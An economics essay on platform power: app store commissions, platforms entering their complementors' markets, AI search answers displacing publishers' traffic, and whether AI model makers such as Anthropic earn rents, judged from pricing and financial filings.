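### When apps become cheap to make

AI coding tools have made apps much cheaper to write, so app stores are a test of what happens when a complement gets cheaper. In the earlier ad example, the platform kept two thirds of the value from cheaper agency work because it could raise the price of its ad space. A store that takes a percentage of users' spending gains only if they spend more in total or if it finds another way to charge.

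Suppose iPhone users spend $10 million a year on budgeting apps, and each app costs $1.4 million a year to build and run. After a 30 per cent commission, developers share $7 million, so five apps can break even. Now suppose AI cuts the annual cost of an app to $100,000. Each new app qualifies for the 15 per cent rate that Apple offers developers earning under $1 million a year, so developers share $8.5 million and 85 apps can break even. Users have far more choice, the average developer still earns no rent, and Apple's commission falls from $3 million to $1.5 million.

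Search ads could more than make up the loss. With 85 similar apps, most users will pick from the first few results. If the top position brings in $1 million of sales a year, a developer keeps $850,000 after commission and needs $100,000 to cover the app's costs, so she could pay up to $750,000 for the position. With dozens of close rivals bidding, she might have to pay nearly all of that. Apple would then collect about $900,000 of the $1 million without raising its 15 per cent commission. Real apps are less alike, and many get their users through social media or word of mouth, so the store's share should be well below this limit.

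The number of new apps doesn't show who gained, because more submissions would fit both halves of the example. Apple also doesn't report its income from commissions or search ads separately. The useful figures would be spending per user, revenue per app and the price developers pay per ad tap. If spending stayed flat while ad prices rose, the store would be collecting the saving.

The evidence on fee cuts suggests how developers and users might split the rest. Europe's highest-earning developers kept their prices the same when Apple's commission fell, and they have no more reason to cut them when their programming costs fall, unless new rivals take their customers. Budgeting apps seem more likely to lose customers this way than Fortnite or a dating service, whose users want to be where the other users are. Games made up about a third of downloads but 81 per cent of spending in the store in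 2016. More small, cheap tools may therefore be useful to many people but add very little to Apple's earnings, while giving its reviewers more apps to check.

### ChatGPT and Claude pay the store too

Model owners are complementors on the iPhone. When someone buys a $20 monthly subscription to ChatGPT or Claude inside the app, Apple's standard terms let it keep $6 a month for the first year and $3 a month after that. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for the research and computing, but Apple charges them the same rates as the developer of a chess app.

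The fee hurts chatbot sellers more, because each subscriber costs money to serve. If the computing costs $8 a month, a 30 per cent fee changes the most profitable price as much as raising that cost to $11.43 would. With straight-line demand, the fee would raise the price by about $1.71. Chatbot users may therefore bear part of the commission, unlike users of a chess app.

Model owners also have a better outside option than most app developers. A customer can subscribe on the company's website and then sign in on the phone, in which case Apple gets no commission. If a quarter of subscription revenue comes through the iPhone app at the first-year rate of 30 per cent, Apple's commission is 7.5 per cent of the total. Google is in a stronger position on Android, since the Play fee on its own Gemini subscriptions is a payment from one part of the company to another.

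For now, OpenAI and Anthropic can avoid Apple's commission in the United States by linking to payment pages outside their apps. If the judge approves Apple's proposal, they would owe Apple $3 a month for each new $20 subscription bought through a link, however good their models become.

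## When a platform does its complementors' work itself

Apple could also write its own chess app and compete with the developers who pay it commission. This is platform entry, in which a platform starts to supply a complement that independent firms already sell on it. iPhone developers call it "Sherlocking", because Apple once built the functions of an independent search app called Watson into its own search program, Sherlock. A platform that charges a fee earns more when its complementors sell more, but after entry it can also gain when they lose sales to its own product.

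Suppose an independent seller on Amazon buys a tent for $35, spends $4 on storing and shipping it, and sells it for $50. Amazon takes a 15 per cent commission, or $7.50, and the seller keeps $3.50. If Amazon sold the tent itself at the same price and cost, it would earn $11. Its gain from entry is the seller's $3.50, plus any extra profit from lowering costs or selling more tents.

By selling a product itself, Amazon can go after profits one product at a time. Zhu and Liu (2018) point out in *Competing with Complementors* that it usually sets commissions for whole categories, such as 6 per cent for computers and 45 per cent for accessories to its own Kindle. Raising the commission on camping gear to 22 per cent would take the same $3.50 from the tent seller, but it would also drive out sellers with thinner margins.

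### Which products platforms take over

In June 2013, Zhu and Liu recorded 163,853 products that only independent sellers offered on Amazon, mostly toys, electronics, sports equipment and household goods. By April 2014, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them itself, or 3 per cent. It favoured products that sold well, cost more and were cheap to ship. The odds that Amazon would start selling a product were 25 per cent higher for products rated above four stars than for those with no ratings.

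Amazon tended to avoid products whose sellers spent time answering customers' questions. Each extra answer a month was associated with about 10 per cent lower odds that Amazon would sell the product itself. Zhu and Liu see this as a sign that Amazon prefers to leave a product to its seller when selling it takes continuing effort.

They then matched each product Amazon had entered with a similar one it had left alone. Prices were about the same, but shipping was $1.84 cheaper on the products Amazon had entered. Their sales rank was 57 per cent lower, meaning they sold more, since the best-selling product has rank 1. The original sellers of these products were six percentage points more likely to have dropped them. Those sellers also cut the number of products they listed on Amazon by 24 per cent relative to unaffected sellers, although Amazon had entered fewer than two of their products on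 average.

Sales rank is measured per product, so we cannot tell from it how many of the extra sales went to Amazon. Zhu and Liu had no data on profit margins. Amazon may also have picked products that it knew were about to grow. Zhu and Liu calculate that a hidden factor would have to change the odds of entry by at least 30 per cent to explain away their results, which is somewhat reassuring but does not rule out such a factor.

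Apple seems to choose differently. Halckenhaeusser and colleagues, cited in Leyden's *Sherlocking* (2026), found that Apple enters app categories where users are dissatisfied, innovation is slow and a few firms dominate. A platform gains from fixing such a market, as in the earlier ad-space example with the powerful agency.

Intel held back more than either company. Its processors need other firms' devices and software to be useful. Gawer and Henderson (2007), in *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets*, found that Intel believed it lacked the capabilities to enter every market around its chips, so it needed outsiders to invest. The outsiders had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested. Intel tried to make its restraint believable through how it organised its business and made decisions. According to Zhu and Liu's summary of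 the study, Intel competed only where a partner's product contained a new interface to the platform.

This is one answer to Farrell and Katz's problem, in which a platform would gain by breaking its promise. But the evidence comes from Intel's side. According to Imperial College London, the study drew on more than seventy interviews with Intel staff and covered fourteen years of decisions, so it can explain what Intel was trying to do but not how much its partners earned.

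Zhu and Liu think the difference between Intel and Amazon comes from how much complementors must invest. A firm that designs a device around an Intel chip has to spend money before it sells anything. A tent seller can list on Amazon with little commitment, so Amazon has less to lose by discouraging her, though it still loses her commission if she leaves. UCLA Anderson Review describes a model, based on the Chinese retailer JD.com, that assumes a platform won't enter a market if doing so would drive out the independent sellers. The data behind it contain only 18 new entries among nearly 2,300 groups of similar products, too few to show what entry caused.

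### When entry brings rivals more customers

In May 2015 Google released Photos, a free Android app for storing and editing pictures, without advance notice. Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2016), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the release. To separate major updates from bug fixes, they used software to search developers' update notes for words such as "new" and "feature".

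The chance that a photography app released a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to entertainment apps. This is a far larger rise than the 9.6 per cent often quoted, because fewer than 2 per cent of all monthly observations included a major update. The 2018 published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, which covers 6,620 apps, gives the same estimate and finds the effect strongest among larger and more diversified developers.

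Foerderer and colleagues attribute the extra updates to attention, arguing that Google Photos made people interested in photography apps. Rival apps did get more reviews, though their ratings did not change. Controlling for the growth in reviews reduced the gap between the two groups after the release from 7.1 points to 4.5. But the updates could also have caused the reviews, since an app that adds features may attract more of them. And because only one category was treated, anything else that affected photography apps that summer would look like an effect of Google Photos. The evidence that updates rose is therefore stronger than the evidence about why, and neither shows whether the developers made more money from their extra work.

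Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012 gives clearer evidence of how customers respond. Facebook made it easy for its users to share pictures through Instagram, while sharing from rival photo apps still took several steps. Li and Agarwal (2017), in *Platform Integration and Demand Spillovers in Complementary Markets*, found that total demand for photo-sharing apps rose, with demand for large rivals rising slightly and demand for small ones falling. According to Texas McCombs' *How One App's Buyout Can Boost Competitors*, Instagram grew from 2.2 million users two months before the integration to 9.2 million two months after it. Over the same period, its ten largest rivals went from 4.1 million users to 5.1 million, and the next ten lost a third of theirs.

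The large rivals' user numbers grew by a quarter, but their share of the combined users of Instagram and the large rivals fell from 65 per cent to 36. If advertisers or investors care about relative size, even these rivals may have been worse off. Four months is also too short to show whether the new users stayed.

The spillover depends on the platform continuing to give complementors access. *Friends or foes?*, a survey of platform entry, describes Meerkat, an app that let Twitter users broadcast live video. Twitter bought a competitor, Periscope, and cut off Meerkat's access to its record of who was connected to whom, after which Meerkat disappeared.

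Leyden's study applies one method to 22 of Apple's entries into app markets between 2016 and 2021, so the results can be compared. Ten were separate apps, such as Translate, and twelve were features built into the iPhone's software. Leyden used a language model to turn each app's description into a list of numbers, so that apps with similar purposes had similar numbers, and counted an app as a competitor if its numbers were close enough to those for Apple's product. In each market, Leyden compared iPhone apps with similar Android apps before and after Apple's entry.

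On average, the iPhone apps collected new ratings slightly faster after Apple entered, which suggests more users. But the increase was among apps that differed from Apple's product, while the closest competitors saw no increase or a slowdown. This fits the Instagram result if the larger rivals were also more distinctive, although Li and Agarwal sorted them by size. Leyden also cites a 2026 study by Jamison and Yu, in which entry by Apple and Google raised downloads of independent apps on balance.

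### Moving, charging more or staying away

Some developers respond before the platform enters their market. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied Android developers after Apple had released a similar product on the iPhone. Apple's release was a reasonable warning that Google might follow. Of 31 cases in which Apple entered a market on its own platform, Google entered the same market 84 per cent of the time, and Apple was first in most of those.

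Wen and Zhu examined three kinds of app: flashlights, podcast players and tools that lock a phone to one app. Developers threatened by Google's possible entry cut updates to those apps by 5.1 per cent and raised their prices by 1.8 per cent. They shifted their effort to other apps, updating existing ones 4 per cent more and releasing between 3 and 10 per cent more new ones. But developers whose threatened apps were popular updated them 7.8 per cent more. Wen and Zhu had predicted this, because a popular app could compete successfully if Google stayed out of the market, or be worth buying if Google entered. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) reports that large incumbents frequently buy successful AI start-ups.

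Little is lost when developers do less work on yet another flashlight app. Wen and Zhu accept that the threat of platform entry may have prevented wasteful duplication while pushing developers into less lucrative areas. Their measures of updates and prices can't distinguish these effects.

Leyden found that about 22 per cent fewer new independent apps appeared in the markets Apple entered, with no overall change in the number that left. A listing costs little to maintain, so an unprofitable app can stay in the store for years. Exits also varied by market, falling significantly in 32 per cent and rising significantly in 27 per cent.

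When Apple introduced a free competitor, the average price of an established app rose by 42 cents, almost entirely because apps that had been free began to charge. One of Leyden's preferred explanations is that Apple takes the users who care most about price, leaving those who are willing to pay. The increase was about twelve times larger when Apple built the feature into the phone than when it released a separate app. It was also concentrated in a few markets, so a typical developer would have seen little change.

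Developers can leave for another platform only if they have one to go to. According to Leyden's summary, *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and Mostajabi, 2024) found that after Apple launched its Files app in 2017, developers who also sold on Android shifted effort there, while those who sold only through Apple worked harder on the apps that Files competed with. Developers with a better outside option thus did less work for the platform that had entered their market.

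### More customers and higher prices, but what profit?

The studies' findings conflict less than they appear to. Amazon sought out successful products, so those products might have grown anyway. Facebook introduced millions of people to photo sharing, and some of them tried other apps. A developer who can add features does better than a seller whose tent is identical to the platform's. But these studies measure outcomes such as updates, ratings, users and prices, not profit. Leyden says Apple and Google don't disclose apps' downloads or revenue, and that the figures vendors sell are estimates.

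Suppose a developer's translation app has 10,000 users and earns 30 cents a year from each through ads, or $3,000 in total. Apple releases a free rival and takes 7,000 of the users. If the developer keeps her app free, she earns $900 a year. If she charges $2 a year and 1,200 of the remaining users pay, she keeps $2,040 after Apple's 15 per cent commission. She does better by charging, so a researcher would record a higher price even though her income has fallen by about a third.

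Apple collects $360 in commission on those subscriptions but received nothing from her ads. A platform's free app may therefore earn it money by pushing rivals to switch from advertising to charging users, even if the platform didn't intend this. Leyden's figures are consistent with this effect but can't be used to test it, because the data include neither ad income nor the prices of in-app purchases on Android.

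The platform's own profit is just as hard to measure. Amazon's extra revenue from the tent has to cover the cost of stock it buys and cannot sell. Google gave away Photos with unlimited storage, which costs money to provide. To calculate a capture share, we would need the change in profit for both the platform and its complementors, plus the gain to users, and these studies measure at best parts of the gain to users. They are good evidence that entry changes what complementors do, but much weaker evidence that it shifts profits to the platform.

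### Search engines that answer the question

A search engine and the pages it finds are complements. For years Google earned money from searches and left the answers to publishers, who earned money when people visited their pages. Google now writes many of the answers itself. Its AI Overviews, launched for American users in 2024, appear above the ordinary results. To produce one, Google's system searches for the user's question and often several related ones, picks out relevant pages, and has a language model write a short answer from them with links to some of the sources. AI Mode, a separate option, replaces the list of results with a conversation.

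When Apple and Amazon entered their complementors' markets, Apple had to write its own translation app and Amazon had to buy its own tents. Google's answers instead draw on pages that publishers paid to produce, so the complementors supply material for a product that competes with them.

Chapekis and Lieb (2025), of the Pew Research Center, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1 per cent of visits. Counting both kinds of link, at most 90 in every thousand searches with a summary led to a click, compared with 150 without one, which is at least 40 per cent fewer.

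But only 18 per cent of the searches produced a summary. Even if the summaries caused the whole difference, they would have reduced clicks across all searches by about 7 per cent. The reduction may have been smaller, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and people may click less when they search for those anyway.

News publishers report much bigger losses. Newman (2026), in the Reuters Institute's annual forecast for journalism, cites data from the analytics firm Chartbeat showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by a third between November 2024 and November 2025. November 2024 was unusually busy because of the American presidential election. The fall also includes every other change in how people find news, and summaries had probably become more common since Pew's study. The effect of the summaries on a news site probably lies between 7 per cent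 and a third, but this range is a judgment, not an estimate.

Google called Pew's method flawed. Its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that the total number of clicks it sent to websites was "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that more of them came from readers who stayed on the page. She gave no figures. Her claim and Pew's can both be true, because if clicks per search fall by 7 per cent but people search 8 per cent more, the total barely changes. Reid also said that some sites were losing visits while others, such as forums and video sites, gained them. Even if the total is steady, a newspaper loses visits when its readers go to a forum instead, while Google earns from the extra searches whichever site people visit.

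Regulators have focused on whether publishers can refuse to let Google use their work in AI answers. In 2025 a publisher could stay out of AI Overviews only by losing the preview text in its ordinary search listings or leaving Google's results altogether. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' work for its AI answers without fair payment or a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 the CMA, which had gained new powers over Google's search business the previous October, proposed that Google let publishers opt out of the summaries and still appear in search.

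A right to opt out would help some publishers more than others. If ten newspapers report the same football result and one withdraws, Google can write the answer from the other nine. The newspaper that withdrew loses its link and gets no extra visits. It would gain bargaining power only if its reporting contained something the others didn't have, or if the newspapers could negotiate together.

The older studies carry over in part. Leyden's finding that the closest competitors gain nothing from Apple's entry suggests that pages with simple facts will suffer most, and long investigations much less. The attention effect probably won't carry over to the simple pages. Discovering photo sharing through Instagram gave people a reason to try another app, but someone who has just read the boiling point of ethanol has no reason to look it up again. Some publishers can charge readers. Seamans and Zhu,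 whom Leyden cites, found that when Craigslist, a free website for classified ads, took local newspapers' advertisers, the most exposed papers raised subscription prices and made their content more distinctive. Small sites that depend on ads and passing visitors can't easily do that.

### Markets that were too small to enter

Amazon left alone 97 per cent of the independent sellers' products in Zhu and Liu's sample during those ten months. It can't have judged all of them unprofitable, but entering a market takes people to choose the product, find a supplier and deal with customers, and in a small market that costs more than Amazon would gain.

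The tent from the earlier example earns a profit of $3.50 per unit and sells 1,200 units a year. A spare pole for it also earns $3.50 per unit but sells only 120 a year. The table shows what Amazon would gain by taking over each product if it won all the sales and paid a fixed yearly cost to manage the line.

| | Tent | Spare pole |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit, which Amazon would take | $4,200 | $420 |
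| Amazon's gain if managing the line costs $2,000 | $2,200 | –$1,580 |
| Amazon's gain if AI cuts that cost to $200 | $4,000 | $220 |

At the lower cost Amazon takes over both products, but at the higher cost it takes over only the tent, because the spare pole would earn too little to cover the cost.

Amazon was less likely to enter product markets where sellers put more effort into answering customers' questions, which is work that language models do cheaply. If Zhu and Liu were right about why Amazon avoided those products, answering questions protects a seller less than it did in 2013. The change should be greater for software and information than for physical goods such as tents, because AI doesn't make warehouses or unsold stock much cheaper. Google can, at almost no extra cost, summarise an answer to a question that ten people ask each year.

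Cheap AI also helps independent sellers compete with each other, which may keep platforms out of small markets by lowering profits there. If other sellers can now find and list the spare pole as easily as Amazon can, competition might cut the profit on each from $3.50 to 50 cents. Amazon would then gain $60 a year by entering and pay $200 to do it, so it would stay out, but the original seller would also make very little. A platform is most dangerous to complementors when it can copy their work but other newcomers can't reach their customers, for example because the platform decides what appears first.

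The EU's Digital Markets Act already bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products, and a bill that American legislators reintroduced in 2026 would stop them from using business users' private data to compete with those users. Leyden argues against blanket rules because the effects of Apple's entries varied so much between markets. That argument is weaker for a platform that can enter thousands of markets at once, because a regulator judging each entry separately could not keep up.

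Developers also have fewer other kinds of app to switch to. Android developers under threat from Google kept innovating because they had other apps that Google was unlikely to copy. Suppose it costs a developer $100,000 to build a budgeting app that would earn $60,000 a year for four years. She makes $140,000 if the platform leaves her alone and loses $40,000 if it copies the app after a year. If she thinks a copy is 80 per cent likely, her expected loss is $4,000 and she won't build it. When only a few kinds of app were at that much risk, she could build a different one.

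A platform that wants such apps built could promise to stay out, as Intel tried to do. But Intel's partners could take some comfort in knowing that, whatever it promised, Intel did not have enough staff to enter every market.

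## Whether AI models are scarce enough to earn rents

Meta can profit from cheap ad tools because there is only one Instagram. A company that sells the AI itself is protected from competition only if its model is hard to replace. In the earlier ad-space example, competing AI suppliers cut the cost of a campaign by three quarters and earned nothing, while a single supplier earned 1,003. The AI market of late 2026 lies somewhere between those cases. Model owners charge far more for an answer than it costs to produce, but so far they have spent nearly all the difference on chips, research and staff.

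### Why prices might fall to cost

Suppose two companies sell equally good models. Each model costs $2 to run per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and both companies charge $10. If one cuts its price to $9, it takes all the customers. The other then cuts its price to $8, and this continues until both charge $2 and neither earns anything towards the cost of building its model. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because only two sellers are needed to eliminate profit.

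Narayanan and Kapur argue in *Up the Stack* that selling access to models comes unusually close to this case. At least three companies have models that perform much alike, and customers can see this from public benchmarks. Research ideas spread quickly, so the companies spend similar amounts to reach a given quality. Any of them can serve the whole world, whereas a railway often had a region to itself. They can change prices at will, and cheaper models just behind the best ones make it hard for them to collude on high prices.

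Customers can also leave easily. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out in *Three theses on AI value capture* that a business using a model through its programming interface can switch provider by changing a setting. Nobody stays with a model because their friends use it, as they might with Facebook.

Narayanan and Kapur also looked at six older industries that needed heavy investment, including railways, electricity and airlines, and found that the firms that built the capacity rarely kept the value it created. In the late 1990s, for example, telecom companies expanded fibre capacity so fast that prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. The exceptions were cloud computing, which made leaving expensive, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which nearly monopolised the most advanced chips. But their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar thinks regulation held down profits in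 railways, electricity and telecoms. If so, model owners, whose prices nobody regulates, might do better.

Narayanan and Kapur doubt that huge sales could make up for thin margins. They calculate that if the industry invests $4 trillion to $8 trillion and has to recoup it over five years from a net margin of 5 per cent, it needs revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. This appears to count the investment twice, because companies subtract depreciation on their equipment before arriving at net profit. An investment of $4 trillion spread over five years is $800 billion a year. If running costs were also $800 billion a year, annual revenue of about $1.7 trillion would cover both and leave a 5 per cent margin. That is a tenth of their lower figure, but still about 25 times the annual revenue of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at its latest quarterly rate.

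Their argument is about the long run, when spending on ever larger models slows, so today's margins can't refute it. They expect model owners to escape competition by selling products that customers find harder to leave than a model sold on its own.

### Open-weight models as a price ceiling

Open-weight models limit what the owners of closed ones can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo wrote in May 2026 that MiniMax M2.5, then the most used Chinese model, cost $1.15 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They argue that many customers would move to the cheaper models if the leading companies raised their prices much.

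But in the same figures, many customers were paying 22 times as much for the closed model. Tokens from different models may not be equally useful, and wrong answers cost money to fix. On Amazon's own coding test, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent of tasks, while Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, passed 65 per cent at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

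Suppose a task costs $2 with Opus, which fails 15% of the time, and 20 cents with Ergo, an open model that fails 35% of the time. If each failure takes $50 of an engineer's time to fix, the average cost of a task is $9.50 with Opus and $17.70 with Ergo. Anthropic could charge up to $10.20 before the customer would save money by switching. If a failure costs only $5 to fix, Ergo is cheaper, and Anthropic would have to cut its price to $1.20 to compete. The most Anthropic can charge is the open model's price plus the difference in failure rates multiplied by the cost of a failure. That limit is low for sorting emails, where failures cost little, and high for changing a bank's software, where they cost a lot.

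A rival closed model can set a lower ceiling on price. If OpenAI sold a model that also passed 85 per cent of the tasks, for $1.50 a task, Anthropic could charge no more than $1.50, however expensive failures were. This matches Farrell and Katz's result that the best supplier of a complement earns a margin equal to its lead over the second best. Open-weight models limit prices for ordinary work, but buyers of the hardest work depend on competition between a few closed models.

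Anthropic's prices fit this pattern. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile, the company's middle-tier model, Opus 5.5, costs $20 per million output tokens, less than Opus 4.6 did, while the more capable Fable 5.1 costs $50.

The gap in quality between open and closed models matters more than the gap in price, and people disagree about whether it is growing or shrinking. In May, a reader who replied to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, and who co-wrote a proposal they cite for a public European AI laboratory, argued that Chinese open models are falling further behind in outside tests, citing an American government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a much larger open-weight model. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, beat Ergo on two coding tests. The best open-weight models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

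Few customers can run a model like Kimi K3 themselves, since it has 2.8 trillion parameters. They can rent it from companies such as Fireworks, which compete to host the same model and so can't charge much more than it costs to run. Open models also give software companies that depend on a model owner a better alternative. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its own model, Composer 2.5, on one of Moonshot's. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of middle-sized countries to fund a shared open model one or two steps behind the best, so that the limit that open models put on prices doesn't depend on Chinese companies continuing to give their models away.

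### What could keep prices above cost

If price competition removes all profit, AI companies lose that source of money for training their next models. Korinek and Vipra (2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*) found fierce competition among the leading companies but thought that their cost structure might eventually concentrate the market. Training a model costs the same however many customers it has, and each extra answer costs little. The same model can also do many kinds of work, so a company that sells to programmers can sell to lawyers without training a new one.

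For example, suppose training costs $10 billion a year and running the model costs $2 per million tokens. A company that sells 2 billion batches of a million tokens needs to charge $7 per batch to break even. One that sells 500 million needs to charge $22. If price competition pushed both to $2, each would lose its $10 billion training cost and at least one would probably leave, letting the other raise its price. Epoch AI estimates, in a figure quoted by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The market may therefore support only a few such models even as the number of customers grows.

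But a high margin on each answer is not necessarily a rent, because a company must keep training new models to keep supplying a leading one. In this example, the company with 2 billion batches could charge $7 for a batch that costs $2 and earn no rent.

Scarce computing power can also stop prices from falling to cost. In the earlier example of two identical models that cost $2 a batch to run, suppose customers want 100 batches and will pay up to $10 for each. If each company has chips for only 60 batches, one that charges $10 still sells the 40 its rival can't supply and earns $320. Selling all 60 earns more than that only at a price above $7.33, so neither company has a reason to charge less. If each had chips for all 100 batches, the price could fall to $2.

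Narayanan and Kapur accept that computing capacity is short but expect investment and better software to end the shortage. A chip shortage also benefits the companies that own the chips. Model owners keep the gain only if they secured their computing before the shortage raised its price.

A technical lead could also earn rents while it lasts. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A company that leads at that standard of work can't charge much for it a year later. This doesn't show that profits are falling, since cheaper chips and better software also lower the company's own costs.

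Sacra reports that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases overtake each other. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of this slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals'. Anthropic still kept its customers, which suggests that companies switch more slowly in practice than they could by changing a setting in their software.

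The lead would last longer if AI sped up the leader's own research. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate that research. In the first week of November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. A few days later it said that it had met the definition, based mainly on what it expected from future models. Narayanan and Kapur think it highly implausible that one company will improve its models so quickly that the others cannot follow. The rivals are automating their research too, so faster research alone doesn't settle whether they can keep up. A six-month lead would be worth more if progress doubled in speed, since the follower would be further behind in ability, but only if the follower sped up less.

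Model owners can also deliberately make their best models scarce. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards, and only approved customers in cybersecurity and life sciences can use it. Those customers have few substitutes, so Anthropic could charge them high prices. But Anthropic also gives up sales to everyone it turns away, and the restrictions follow the areas where misuse would be most dangerous, so safety explains the restrictions better than price does. Such restrictions would matter more for rents if the leading companies all kept their strongest models for themselves or a few partners.

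### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November before it sold shares to the public, is the best evidence on whether a model owner earns rents. The 2026 figures below come from Sacra's summary and the operating results in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. First-quarter computing costs and operating loss are calculated by subtracting later quarters from published totals.

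| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Computing as a share of revenue | 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit | –$1.7bn | $1.0bn | –$0.6bn |

The much higher margin in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is probably the margin on serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion, which leaves a margin of 85 per cent. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in those six months, so at least $6.5 billion of that went to other uses, mostly research.

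The 85 per cent shows that prices are still above the cost of running the models, but the operating result shows that Anthropic has to spend most of the difference to stay competitive. The third-quarter loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, without which the operating margin would have been about 8 per cent. Excluding share-based pay as well gives Anthropic's preferred figure of 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Share-based pay is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the 8 per cent is the better guide. By comparison, the judge in Epic's case put the App Store's operating margin above 70 per cent.

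Price competition explains little of the fall in margin so far. Between the second and third quarters, price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million, or 3 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The company mainly blames $5 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. As the earlier example suggests, the chip shortage gave part of the scarcity profit to whoever owned the spare machines.

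Anthropic does not keep all of the revenue. Amazon and Google supply its computing, own stakes in it and resell its models to their cloud customers (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If a customer buys $100 of Claude through one of them, Anthropic records all $100 as revenue and the cloud's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, about 20 cents of each dollar according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, so comparing the two companies' revenues is misleading. Futurum Group also says that Anthropic books the clouds' cuts under sales and marketing. If so, the 85 per cent margin excludes them, and the true margin on cloud sales is lower.

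Anthropic's customers are less concentrated than its suppliers. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of about $1.7 billion each, and none accounted for more than a tenth. Sacra puts the share of revenue from customers outside the top five at 79 per cent in the third quarter, so dependence on the largest is falling. A buyer of that size can still bargain, as a large agency network does with Google. Kahn notes that much of the revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, but existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

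Anthropic has much less freedom to leave its suppliers. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $69.8 billion in the year to September 2027, which is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers had signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 per cent, by value, of seven infrastructure deals worth $630 billion, so it would still owe suppliers that money if competition forced its prices down.

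Investors still expect rents. Anthropic sold shares on 18 November at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). For investors to earn a steady 10 per cent a year at that price, Anthropic would need annual profits of $150 billion. At an operating margin of 15 per cent, and before allowing for tax, that would take at least $1 trillion in annual revenue, about 15 times its third-quarter rate. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so the expectation isn't absurd, but the margin would have to hold as sales grow. The share price is evidence only of what buyers believe about future scarcity.

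### The chip supplier's margin

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 per cent of revenue. Net income is measured after tax and can include investment gains, so this margin isn't exactly comparable with an operating margin. Even so, Nvidia's profit was nearly four times Anthropic's revenue, while Anthropic made a small loss.

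Garicano and Saa-Requejo trace this to a bottleneck at TSMC, which manufactures the chips. AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of one of its most advanced processes in 2025, and they cite a forecast of 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies hold multi-year contracts for this capacity and for memory chips, which newcomers couldn't match quickly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo add that Nvidia and TSMC ration supplies instead of charging as much as customers would pay, probably to help the market grow. If that is right, the chip companies could be earning even more.

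Some of this scarcity could disappear. Google already designs its own AI chips, and Anthropic has agreed to lease some of them. A model owner that can choose among several kinds of chip has a better outside option when it bargains with Nvidia. But these chips need advanced factories too, so competition between designers may move the profit from Nvidia to TSMC rather than to model owners.

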